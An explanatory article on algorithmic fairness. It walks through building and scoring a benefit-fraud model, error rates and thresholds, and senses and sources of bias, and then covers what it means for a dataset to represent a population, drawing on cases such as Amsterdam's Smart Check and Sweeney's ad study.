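# How Datasets Represent Populations and What Formal Fairness Criteria for AI Can and Cannot Show

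## How a prediction system is built from data and scored

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, rank or sort people do so fairly. Banks use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Most of these systems learn patterns from records of past cases and apply them to new people. Researchers test the results against statistical conditions, such as making mistakes about men as often as about women. They disagree about how much passing such a test proves.

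The field took shape after 2010. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed in *Fairness through awareness* that people who are similar for the purpose of a task should receive similar treatment. Data Responsibly's course slides, *Fairness*, take their definition of individual fairness from that paper. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta showed that the ads Google served to job seekers differed with the gender set in their profiles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, much of the literature followed from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The field has had a standard textbook since Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), but it has no agreed definition of fairness. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the notes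 to a Harvard lecture, Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) report dozens of proposed definitions over a decade, with no consensus on any of them.

Nearly all of this work began with systems that make one prediction about one person. General-purpose language models have no single label to predict or decision to make, since the same model may draft a reference letter and summarise a medical file, but they raise the same questions in another form about whom the data describe and who bears the errors. The terms are still easiest to learn from the older kind of system, which governments are still building. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to help choose which benefit claims its staff should review.

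### From a question to a decision

Suppose a city pays a benefit to residents on low incomes and wants to know which applications to investigate before it pays. It must first choose what to predict, and real agencies have chosen differently. DWP runs a model on requests for advances, the early payments for people waiting for their first money from Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. According to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent, and fraud requires intent. Amsterdam's "Smart Check", which the city piloted in 2023, estimated whether an application was worth investigating, which is a judgement by staff. The invented city chooses a plainer target. It predicts whether an application is incorrect, meaning that a full check would find the applicant not entitled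 to the money.

The city now needs a dataset, a table with one row for each past application and one column for each recorded fact. Over a year, it picks 10,000 applications at random and has officers check every one in full, which is expensive. The officers find that 1,000 are incorrect.

Most of the columns are features, meaning facts the city will already have when somebody applies. Smart Check used 15 of them. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists information about address, housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. None of the features recorded an applicant's gender or racial background, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies, meaning they could still carry information about such traits.

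One column is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it is 1 for an incorrect claim and 0 for a correct one. The label is only as accurate as the judgement of the person who recorded it. In the British system, a referral counts as correct when an official refuses the payment, according to the department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). A fraudster who fools the official is therefore recorded as a legitimate claimant, and an honest person whom the official wrongly refuses is recorded as a fraud.

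Training is the search for a rule that turns features into an estimate of the label. The ideal rule would give, for each combination of features, the fraction of incorrect applications among all the people who share it. The textbook's chapter *Classification* likens this to a lookup table. The city could not fill in the table, because 15 yes-or-no features already give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, over three times as many as the city has rows, and income can take many more than two values. A learning algorithm instead fits a simpler formula, for example by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between its estimates and the labels. This pulls the estimates towards the frequencies in the data. If the formula gives the same estimate to ten rows, three of them incorrect, an estimate of 0.3 produces a total squared error of 2.1, compared with 2.5 for an estimate of 0.5 and 3 for an estimate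 of 0.

The result is a risk score between 0 and 1 for each applicant. If the scores are right, about three in ten of the people who score 0.3 have made an incorrect application, though the score doesn't show which ones.

A model's scores depend on the make-up of its training dataset, which caused problems for Amsterdam. The city built its dataset from past investigations. Investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's code and documents, and their analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy". In their ordinary work, staff had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. To see the effect of such a gap, suppose an application in the invented city has features that are equally common among correct and incorrect claims. These features don't help to predict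 whether the application is incorrect, so its chance of being incorrect is the citywide 10%. A model trained on a dataset in which half the claims are incorrect would score it at 0.5.

To act on a score, the city needs a threshold above which it flags an application for investigation. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that a threshold turns any risk score into a yes-or-no classifier, and that fairness research has mostly studied the classifications rather than the scores. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is judged to be. For an applicant with score *r*, leaving the file alone misses an error with probability *r*, and flagging it causes a needless investigation with probability 1 − *r*. If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless investigation, flagging does less expected harm when 4*r* exceeds 1 − *r*, or when *r* exceeds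 0.20. The invented city uses this threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. Someone at the city has to decide the ratio, because no dataset contains it. Amsterdam used a threshold of 0.56, which seems stricter, but suspicious cases were overrepresented in the data behind its scores, so the effective threshold was lower than 0.56.

Before training began, the city randomly set aside 1,000 of its 10,000 rows as test data and kept the other 9,000 as training data. A flexible enough model can memorise every label in the training data, even those that arose by chance, and still be useless for new applicants. Its results on the test data are a much better guide to how it will perform, but only for people like those in the file. Because the training and test data come from the same table, a faulty label or a skewed selection of cases affects both, and the test will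 not reveal it.

Amsterdam therefore went beyond its test data and ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. In 2023 the city used a revised version in the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the live model mainly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. The journalists found the decline in performance hard to explain fully but suspected that the threshold was too low. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

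In the last step, an officer in the invented city reads each flagged file and decides whether to pay. Real agencies differ in what they tell the staff who do this. DWP mixes high-risk requests with control cases, shows its staff no score and does not tell them that a model made the referral. Amsterdam's staff knew which applications the algorithm had marked. One employee checked whether the mark was justified, a second investigated and a third made the decision. The city trained them to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

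An unnecessary flag burdens the applicant even when the officer makes the right final decision. Investigators in Amsterdam could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The burden in Britain is typically smaller. DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model flags and an official then approves.

How an agency describes a flag matters too. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood told an MP that October that the department does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Her statement is consistent with the advances model, still in use in April 2026, only if a check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation. The MP had also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, the British legal term for traits such as age, race and sex,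 but the answer did not include them.

### Counting the errors

Each of the 1,000 applications in the test data, one per applicant, has a flag from the model and a label from a full check. The flag and the label combine to give four kinds of result.

| | Incorrect application | Correct application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives | 180 false positives | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 750 |
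| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged the application, which is bad news for the applicant. Almost every statistical test of fairness starts from a table like this one, and the rates that matter most are these:

| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applications that are incorrect | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
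| Share flagged | Share of all applications that the model flags | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |
| True positive rate | Among incorrect applications, the share flagged | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| False positive rate | Among correct applications, the share flagged | 180 / 900 | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Among flagged applications, the share that are incorrect | 70 / 250 | 28% |

The false positive rate causes the most confusion. Its denominator is everyone who does not have the outcome, here the 900 people whose applications are correct, so it gives the chance that a correct application is investigated anyway. The textbook chapter and Procaccia and de Raaij both define it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number flagged, which gives the false discovery rate, or one minus the positive predictive value.

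It is easy to confuse the share of correct applications that are flagged with the share of flagged applications that are correct. The same 180 people are 20% of those with correct applications and 72% of those flagged. They are also 18% of all applicants, a figure that Amsterdam called the false positive share and chose as its measure. A newspaper could report that the system "is wrong 72% of the time" or that it "wrongly flags one honest applicant in five", and both would describe the same results from the same model.

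Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is the most familiar measure but one of the least useful here, because a worthless model can have high accuracy when the outcome is rare. The invented model classifies 70 + 720 = 790 applications correctly, or 79%. A rule that never flagged anybody would classify 900 correctly, or 90%, but would miss every case of the outcome.

All of these rates except the base rate move with the threshold. With the model unchanged and only the cut-off shifted, the same 1,000 applications might come out as follows:

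| Threshold | Flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 75 | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 250 | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 450 | 90% | 40% | 20% |

A lower threshold flags more of the incorrect applications but also more of the correct ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, a standard way to show how well a score separates incorrect applications from correct ones. A better model would have a higher true positive rate at each false positive rate, but the city would still have to choose a threshold.

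The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well. If *b* is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

With a TPR of 70%, an FPR of 20% and a base rate of 10%, this gives the 28% in the table. If the TPR and FPR stay the same but the base rate falls to 1%, the positive predictive value drops to about 3%. The model is as likely as before to flag a correct or an incorrect application, but fewer applications are incorrect, so a larger share of its flags are wrong.

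The invented city can compute all of this because its officers checked every application in the test data. An agency running a live system usually learns the outcomes only of the applications it flagged, which are the top row of the table. It can calculate the share flagged and the positive predictive value, but not the true or false positive rate, because nobody investigates the rest. DWP partly fills this gap by also sending officials a random sample of low-risk requests. From its sampling, the department calculates that fraud is 2.9 times as common among the requests its model flags as in a random control sample.

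The matching ratio for the invented city is 28% to 10%, or 2.8. Such a ratio does not determine the positive predictive value, since 29% against a base rate of 10% and 2.9% against a base rate of 1% both give 2.9. The British base rate is also uncertain. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024/25 came to between zero and £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid. Officials rejected about 2,300 flagged requests a year, which *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) puts at under 0.2% of all advances. That figure covers only the cases they caught, while the base rate would also include the ones they missed.

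## What researchers mean by bias

Suppose an agency finds that it investigates correct claims from one group more often than from another. Many people would call that bias, but they might mean different things by it. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the term as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" linked to attributes such as race or gender. Because an outcome can be unjust or inaccurate without being both, two people can agree on every number about a system and still disagree about whether it is biased.

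### Three senses of the word

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one that reads two kilos too heavy half the time and two kilos too light the other half is imprecise but unbiased. Either kind of error can occur without anyone having done anything wrong.

In ethics and law, a decision is biased if it departs from a standard for how people should be treated. An employer who gives applicants lower scores because of their sex is biased in this sense, whatever the scores were meant to estimate.

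People also call a pattern biased when an accurate record carries over an injustice in society. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, so results with 5% women would have been accurate. Suresh and Guttag leave it to the people affected and other stakeholders to decide whether the results should reflect that figure. Google had by then changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

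A model can be biased in some of these senses and not in others. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a philosophical survey, gives the example of a university that trains a model on its past students to predict which new ones will succeed. Suppose the university defines success as good first-year grades. Among students with the same school record, 80% of the majority group and 60% of an equally large minority group get good grades (these figures are invented). The gap exists because the university treats minority students badly.

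A model that scores the two groups at 0.8 and 0.6 has no statistical bias, since its estimates match the frequencies. But the minority group's lower score reflects the university's bad treatment of minority students. If the admissions office rejects everyone below 0.7, it rejects minority applicants because of how the university would have treated them, and most people would call that morally biased.

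A model that scores everyone with that school record at 0.7 is statistically biased, because its scores are ten percentage points too low for the majority and ten too high for the minority. Many people would still prefer it for admissions. It would be the worse choice for allocating free tutoring, because its scores don't show who needs help. The moral judgment of the model therefore depends on how its scores are used, even though its statistical bias is the same in both cases.

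Fazelpour and Danks therefore define algorithmic bias neutrally, as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, and ask people to name the standard. They think much of the dispute over COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, comes from people using different standards. Its defenders mostly meant that it was statistically unbiased and its critics that it was morally biased, and both can be right if the training data record an injustice.

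Even statistical bias has to be measured against a stated standard. Fazelpour and Danks measure it against the training data, which may differ from the truth. If lecturers mark minority students' work too low (an instance of label bias), predictions that match the recorded grades are unbiased relative to the grades but biased relative to the quality of the work.

### Where bias comes from

In *Bias in computer systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an early classification of biases by origin, which Birhane's entry summarises. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use.

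The student model could have all three kinds of bias. The university's treatment of minority students is a pre-existing bias. Technical bias could arise because the model needs success expressed as a number, and grades are the number available. If the university built the model to decide whom to offer tutoring and the admissions office later used it to reject applicants, the resulting bias would be emergent. These categories give a rough idea of who has to act, but they are broad. A badly chosen label and a formula too simple for the data could both count as technical bias, though they need different fixes.

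Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021 version) makes finer distinctions, identifying seven sources of harm across the stages of building and using a model. The last column applies each to the student model.

| Source | What goes wrong | Possible form in the student model |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | An accurate picture of the world leads to harmful results | The university's own conduct lowers minority grades |
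| Representation bias | The data contain too little of some part of the population | The file has few minority students |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest | First-year grades stand in for success |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups in which the same facts mean different things | A paid job predicts low grades in one group and not in another |
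| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen the gaps in performance | Designers maximise overall accuracy at a small group's expense |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or measures do not suit the people the model will score | Designers test it on another university's students |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Admissions staff reject applicants with a tutoring tool |

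Researchers divide bias by source because a remedy for one source may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose model rates few women as suitable for a job also adds data on more women, but his model doesn't improve. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and the ratings he adds reflect the same prejudice as the original ones.

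They express this with functions. One function, *s*, draws a sample from the population, and another, *t*, turns the outcome of interest, *Y*, into the recorded label, *Y*′. Collecting more data changes *s*, but every new record still passes through *t*, so if *t* is flawed, the model learns the same mistake from more examples. More data will probably not fix historical bias either, because the problem lies in *Y* itself, although a designer could deliberately over-sample some cases to counteract it.

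The student model is hard to classify in this scheme because the 20-point gap could be historical bias, measurement bias or both. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, but the difference still matters to the university. If minority students catch up in their second year, first-year grades were a poor stand-in for success, and a different label would help. If the bad treatment continues until graduation, second-year grades will show the same gap, and the remedy is to change the treatment. First-year grades alone can't distinguish these situations, so someone has to find out what happens at the university.

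Fazelpour and Danks also go through the stages, but they start earlier, with the decision about what to predict. Success could mean grades, the respect of fellow students, a prestigious employer or a high salary, and people in the university will bargain over the choice. They also follow the model further into use. If the university offers support only to students below a certain average, some students have a reason to let their grades slip. Records can also mislead because the university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

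Fazelpour and Danks's account allows the most exact verdict on the hard case. The model that scores the groups at 0.8 and 0.6 is statistically unbiased when measured against first-year grades, but it is morally biased as an admissions rule, and part of the fault may lie in the choice of what to predict. The account can't settle which moral standard to use. Some members of the university will care most about keeping students enrolled, others about making up for past injustice or getting a return on the money spent. People with different values can sometimes agree on one policy in politics, but Fazelpour and Danks think this almost never happens with algorithms, because each weighting of the values gives the designers a different quantity to optimise and so a different model.

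### Two kinds of harm

The student model could cause somebody to lose a place at university. This is an allocative harm, which occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that the group exists. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues drew this distinction in 2017, and much of the field has adopted it.

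Safiya Umoja Noble's research on Google is a well-known study of representational harm. In 2009 Noble searched for "black girls" and got a page full of pornography, although the query contained no sexual word. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), she describes repeating the search later, while looking for something to show a group of girls, and getting the same result. In an excerpt published in Time, she attributes such results to users' clicks and the priority given to paid advertising, and connects them to much older American stereotypes of black women. Google changed the results in 2012, about five months after Noble wrote about them in a magazine. In 2016 a teenager showed that an image search for "three black teenagers" returned mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures.

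Noble read results pages closely over several years but did not draw a random sample of searches, so the work can't establish how common such pages were. It does show that they appeared repeatedly for an ordinary query on the dominant search engine. The statistical sense of bias is of little use here because a results page has no true value to depart from, and a ranking that perfectly predicted users' clicks could still degrade the people it depicts.

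Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not. To count such ads for *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she took 63 first names that earlier research had linked to black or white Americans, found 2,184 real people with those names, and searched for each full name on google.com and on the news site reuters.com, where Google also supplied the ads. Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some were neutral, and others used the word "arrest".

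On reuters.com, 60% of the company's ads for black-identifying names mentioned arrest (291 of 488), compared with 48% for white-identifying names (308 of 638). Sweeney puts the relative difference at 25%. On google.com, nearly all of the company's ads suggested an arrest record, and the larger gap was in which names drew an ad at all. Black-identifying names made up 38% of the sample but drew 85% of the ads (366 of 432). The pattern had exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew an arrest ad in 81% of cases on reuters.com. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record under the name.

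The cause remained unclear. Instant Checkmate said that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names and had not sorted them by first name, which would point to Google's delivery system and the public's behaviour. Sweeney did not measure whether anybody lost a job or a loan because of an ad. Suresh and Guttag, in the 2019 version of their paper, use the study to distinguish the two kinds of harm. The harm would be allocative if the ads led lenders to turn down black applicants, but the ads would spread a stereotype even if no lender ever saw them. They add that the mathematical definitions of fairness mostly concern classification and decision-making, and so address allocative harms.

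### How researchers use the word

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers about bias in systems that process written text. They sorted the papers by why each one treated bias as a problem and by what its technique measured or reduced. Many papers fell into more than one category.

| Category | Papers giving it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
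|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The 23 papers with a vague motivation or none make up 16% of the total. Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent moral concern in 32% of the papers; often the only worry was that the system would perform less well. They do not say how many papers left "bias" undefined, but they write that most papers failed to engage critically with what bias is.

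Thirty of the surveyed papers invoked allocative harm, often with the hypothetical example of a stereotype in a language model later distorting the screening of job applications, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce such harm. The term "racial bias" also covered different findings. In some papers it meant that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words, and in others that a system rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. Only the second harm depends on how a person writes. The survey covers papers only up to May 2020, before the rise of chatbots, but Birhane still cites it to describe the current state of the field.

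Other critics object to the word itself. Birhane reports that Black feminist scholars and researchers in science and technology studies argue that "bias" is too abstract a name for racism or misogyny. In their view, the word makes harm look like an accidental error that engineers can remove from an otherwise sound system, when the system may be working as an oppressive institution intended. Blodgett and colleagues similarly argue that proposing technical fixes, such as new datasets, presupposes that the system should exist.

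The objection is strongest against the statistical sense of bias, which defines a biased estimate as one that misses a true value. It is weaker against the moral sense, because a system's purpose can itself be biased, and the right response may then be to shut the system down.

A claim of bias can be specific enough to test, and people can make it without proving what anyone intended. Sweeney tested the hypothesis that arrest ads did not differ by race, and the counts refuted it. Instant Checkmate's explanation of how it had chosen its ads did not change those counts. US employment regulators make a similar comparison, also without considering intent. An employer may be held responsible for discrimination if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is below 80% of another's. If a neutral ad counts as the favourable outcome, the rates from reuters.com are 40% for black-identifying names and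 52% for white-identifying ones, a ratio of 78%.

That would be low enough to raise a claim if the ads were hiring decisions, but Sweeney notes that employment law would help only a person who had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the ad. This kind of test also measures only the difference between groups, so Instant Checkmate could have passed it by showing arrest ads equally often for every name, including the names of people who had never been arrested.

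## What it means for a dataset to represent a population

In Suresh and Guttag's list, representation bias means too little data on some part of the population. How much is too little depends on what "represent" means, and people use the word in several ways. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word's history and concludes that it "can rarely stand alone".

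### Five meanings of "representative"

In 1895 Anders Kiær, the director of Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey of part of a population could replace a full count. Some statisticians thought the idea dangerous. Kiær promised an "approximate miniature" of the country and tried two ways of getting one. In one survey he selected people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody could favour a particular class. In another he used the census to choose districts that matched the country's industries and geography, and sent his staff to rich and poor houses as well as middle-class ones.

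A sample can be called representative because it has the same proportions as the population, however its members were chosen, or because it was drawn at random, which gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. An unlucky random draw can contain too many rich people, and a sample that matches the population on occupation can still be wrong about health. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman persuaded most of the profession to prefer random selection, because it allows a margin of error that holds at a stated rate whatever the population is like. He used the word "representative" for the method rather than the sample. Kino Zhao argues for the older idea of a balanced sample in *Sample representation in the social sciences* (2020), because social scientists can seldom draw at random and a researcher with an imperfect sample needs to know what is wrong with it.

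Coverage requires some cases of every relevant kind and ignores their proportions, as on Noah's Ark.

A typical instance is a single case that stands for the rest. In the 1929 bestseller *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd portrayed American life through one city, Muncie, Indiana. They wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but also one with a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. Muncie had a growing black population, which the Lynds left out of their results, so their typical city was closer to an ideal than to an average.

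In politics, a representative speaks for other people and need not resemble them. In the nineteenth century, the US Department of Agriculture began relying on volunteer farmers to estimate local harvests. It wanted farmers with unusually good judgement, who by definition differed from their neighbours. The estimates proved inaccurate, and in the 1920s the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. It later moved to random samples, which resembled the farming population more closely but ended the long relationships with volunteers. Chasalow and Levy see the same tension in projects that consult the people an AI system affects, since a panel can resemble a community without having any power over the system.

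The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued the uses of "representative" in four papers of 1979 and 1980, including its use as praise without justification. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) looked for the same uses in papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At NeurIPS, 66 of 108 papers appealed to coverage, meaning that the data include the population's variety, and 15 to a miniature, meaning that the data match its proportions. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, 27 of 32 papers appealed to coverage and 10 to a miniature. Ten of the NeurIPS papers called their data representative without giving a reason. One of them described its passages from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". A reader who knows the word from opinion polls could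 easily mistake a claim about variety for one about proportions.

### Proportion and reliability

Suppose an agency tests a model on 10,000 people who match the population's proportions exactly. A group that makes up half the population has 5,000 members in the test set, and a group that makes up 1% has 100. Suppose also that the model is truly right about 90% of the people in every group. The accuracy that the agency measures will still vary by chance with the particular people in the test. For a true accuracy *p* and a group of *n* people, about 95% of random draws fall within this margin of the truth:

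1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

| Group | Members in the test set | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the population | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| A tenth of the population | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 1% of the population | 100 | 5.9 |
| Women in the 1% group, if they are half of it | 50 | 8.3 |
| Those women in one of three equal age bands | 17 | 14.3 |

The test set matches the population's proportions exactly, but the measured accuracy will usually fall between 89% and 91% for the largest group and between 84% and 96% for the 1% group. Measuring both groups with equal precision would take 5,000 members of the small group, and a proportionate test set with that many would contain 500,000 people. Over-sampling the small group requires far fewer people, and weights can restore the proportions when calculating accuracy for the whole population.

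Error rates are harder to measure than accuracy because they have smaller denominators. If 10% of the small group have incorrect claims, as in the invented city, the true positive rate is calculated from only ten people. If the true rate is 70%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

These margins concern what a test can detect. Separately, a shortage of training examples may make a model worse for a group, as some research on facial analysis suggests. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two kinds of sample as training data for predicting income, using census records of 195,665 working Californians. White people were 62.2% of the total and Native Americans 0.9%. One training sample of about 31,000 people kept the population's proportions, so it would include roughly 280 Native Americans. Another favoured people whose records had few close neighbours in the data.

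The proportionate sample predicted income almost as well as the full training data did, while the coverage sample's average squared error was about 5% higher. But the coverage sample reduced a measure of the difference in predicted income between White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16. Another way of sampling for coverage changed both the error and the gap much less. The groups' real incomes may differ, so a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate, but the experiment shows that a sample can be better for the population as a whole and worse on a comparison between groups.

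The last two rows of the table show the effect of combining attributes. Each new attribute divides the cells again, and the number of cells also depends on how the file groups people. In the California study, nine race categories, two sexes and three age bands made 54 cells.

Researchers deal with very small groups in different ways. The software package *meval* (2025) lets users set a minimum group size for analysis, which keeps noisy estimates out of the results but excludes people in smaller groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one statistical model to the results from all the groups. The method gave reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 members, though such estimates depend on assumptions about how the groups resemble each other.

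*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure of unfairness that counts a group's gap as zero unless its confidence interval excludes zero. This stops chance differences from looking like bias. But in a group of 100, a real gap of five points would usually count as zero too, so an audit could show the least unfairness for the groups with the least data.

### Representative of whom?

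A sample can represent only a particular population, which users of a dataset often don't state. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), data should be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. A tool for hiring warehouse staff in Lisbon would therefore need data suited to applicants for those jobs, and data on Europeans in general might not be suitable.

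The passage doesn't quantify "sufficiently". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the qualifier can be seen as weakening the duty to address representation bias. Some qualifier seems unavoidable because the cells shrink so quickly, but a developer could at least state the largest margin of error it will accept and for which groups.

Often nobody knows the target population well enough to check a sample against it. Andrew Gelman (2023), a statistician at Columbia University, told a reader of his blog that he didn't think "representative sample" had a formal definition, and that what it means depends on how the sample is used. A specialist in sampling replied that the term should be dropped, because sampling theory describes procedures and can't be used to show that any single sample is representative. The specialist quoted what the statistician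 Alan Stuart called the central paradox of sampling, which is that we can compare a sample with the population only on details we already know, and if we knew everything about the population, we would have no reason to sample.

Populations also change. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged black customers the standard premium but paid them only two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing the 1870 census and other data that showed higher mortality. Activists answered that figures from the era of slavery could not represent the future of free people. They also argued that equal treatment was a right even if the figures were correct, an objection that better data would not have answered. Data can also fail to represent the relevant population when a model is used in a new place. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, points out that a sample can represent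 one population perfectly and still provide no information about a model's performance in another.

The hardest population to represent is all of humanity. Chasalow and Levy recall a Jorge Luis Borges story about a group that tries to set up a congress representing everyone. One delegate might represent cattlemen, or Uruguayans, or men with red beards, and the group finds that the only complete congress is the world itself. The makers of a general-purpose dataset likewise have to choose which differences between people count.

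### How people get into the data

In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* surveyed more than 10 million Americans about the presidential election and received 2.4 million replies. It predicted 57% for Alfred Landon and 43% for Franklin Roosevelt, who won with 62%. By the formula above, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, but the magazine underestimated Roosevelt's share by 19 points. Its sampling procedure favoured wealthy people, and most of those it approached did not reply. Kino Zhao reports a dispute over how much each of these problems contributed to the error. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance but not errors due to selection.

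Most data that AI developers use have been through some such selection. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a dataset of church buildings drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, in which two-thirds of the entries come from Germany, France, the UK and Spain. Its makers thought this reflected the activity of local Wikipedia editors more than the number of churches. Medical records cover the people who reached a participating hospital. A review of American studies that trained clinical models found that 71% used patients from at least one of California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed no patients. A file of past benefit applicants omits people who were entitled to benefits but never applied. Amsterdam's file of past investigations omitted everyone staff had not chosen to investigate.

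Selection distorts an estimate when being in the data is correlated with the quantity being estimated. Random selection makes that correlation zero on average, though not in every sample. When selection is not random, the usual correction is reweighting. The sample for the National Comorbidity Survey, an American study of mental illness, was 47.5% male, while a larger health survey estimated that the population was 49.1% male, so the researchers gave men's answers slightly more weight. In a simple version of the calculation, each man counts as 49.1 / 47.5 = 1.03 people and each woman as 50.9 / 52.5 = 0.97.

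Weighting works if the men in the sample resemble the men outside it in whatever the survey measures. If men with depression are less likely to answer, the weighted sample will have the right share of men but still too few people with depression. Weighting also can't add information. Suppose young men are 10% of a population but only ten people in a sample of 1,000. Counting each of them more heavily can correct their share, but any estimate about young men still rests on ten people. If the sample includes no young men, weighting can't correct their share at all.

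Weighting also requires choosing which characteristics to weight by and having a trustworthy population count for each. The American survey adjusted for seven characteristics, including race and education. A similar German survey used four, including employment, and an Australian one made no adjustment. Kino Zhao found that researchers give very little reasoning for their choices in such surveys.

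Some research does not need a representative sample. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, asks researchers to justify their choice of sample for a stated target population, but accepts that an unrepresentative sample can be suitable for comparisons within it.

### Datasets that claim diversity

Dataset makers often promise "diversity", which is closest to coverage. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, and found that many of the accompanying papers did not make clear what "diverse" meant. Makers explicitly justified the need for diverse data for only 52.9% of the datasets. Diversity referred to contents such as objects, scenes or vocabulary in 58 datasets, and to the people depicted in only 16. Even the narrower term "diverse weather" meant nine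 categories in one dataset and three in another.

The papers also left out much of what a reader would need to check the claim. Of 21 datasets that researchers had collected in the real world, 13 came without information on who collected the data, where and when. About three-quarters of all the datasets came with no discussion of the collection method's limits. Nearly half relied on a trained model's performance as evidence, although a model can do well by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data. Zhao and colleagues ask dataset makers to define diversity, say how they measured it and test whether the finished data have it. The review covers papers only up to September 2022.

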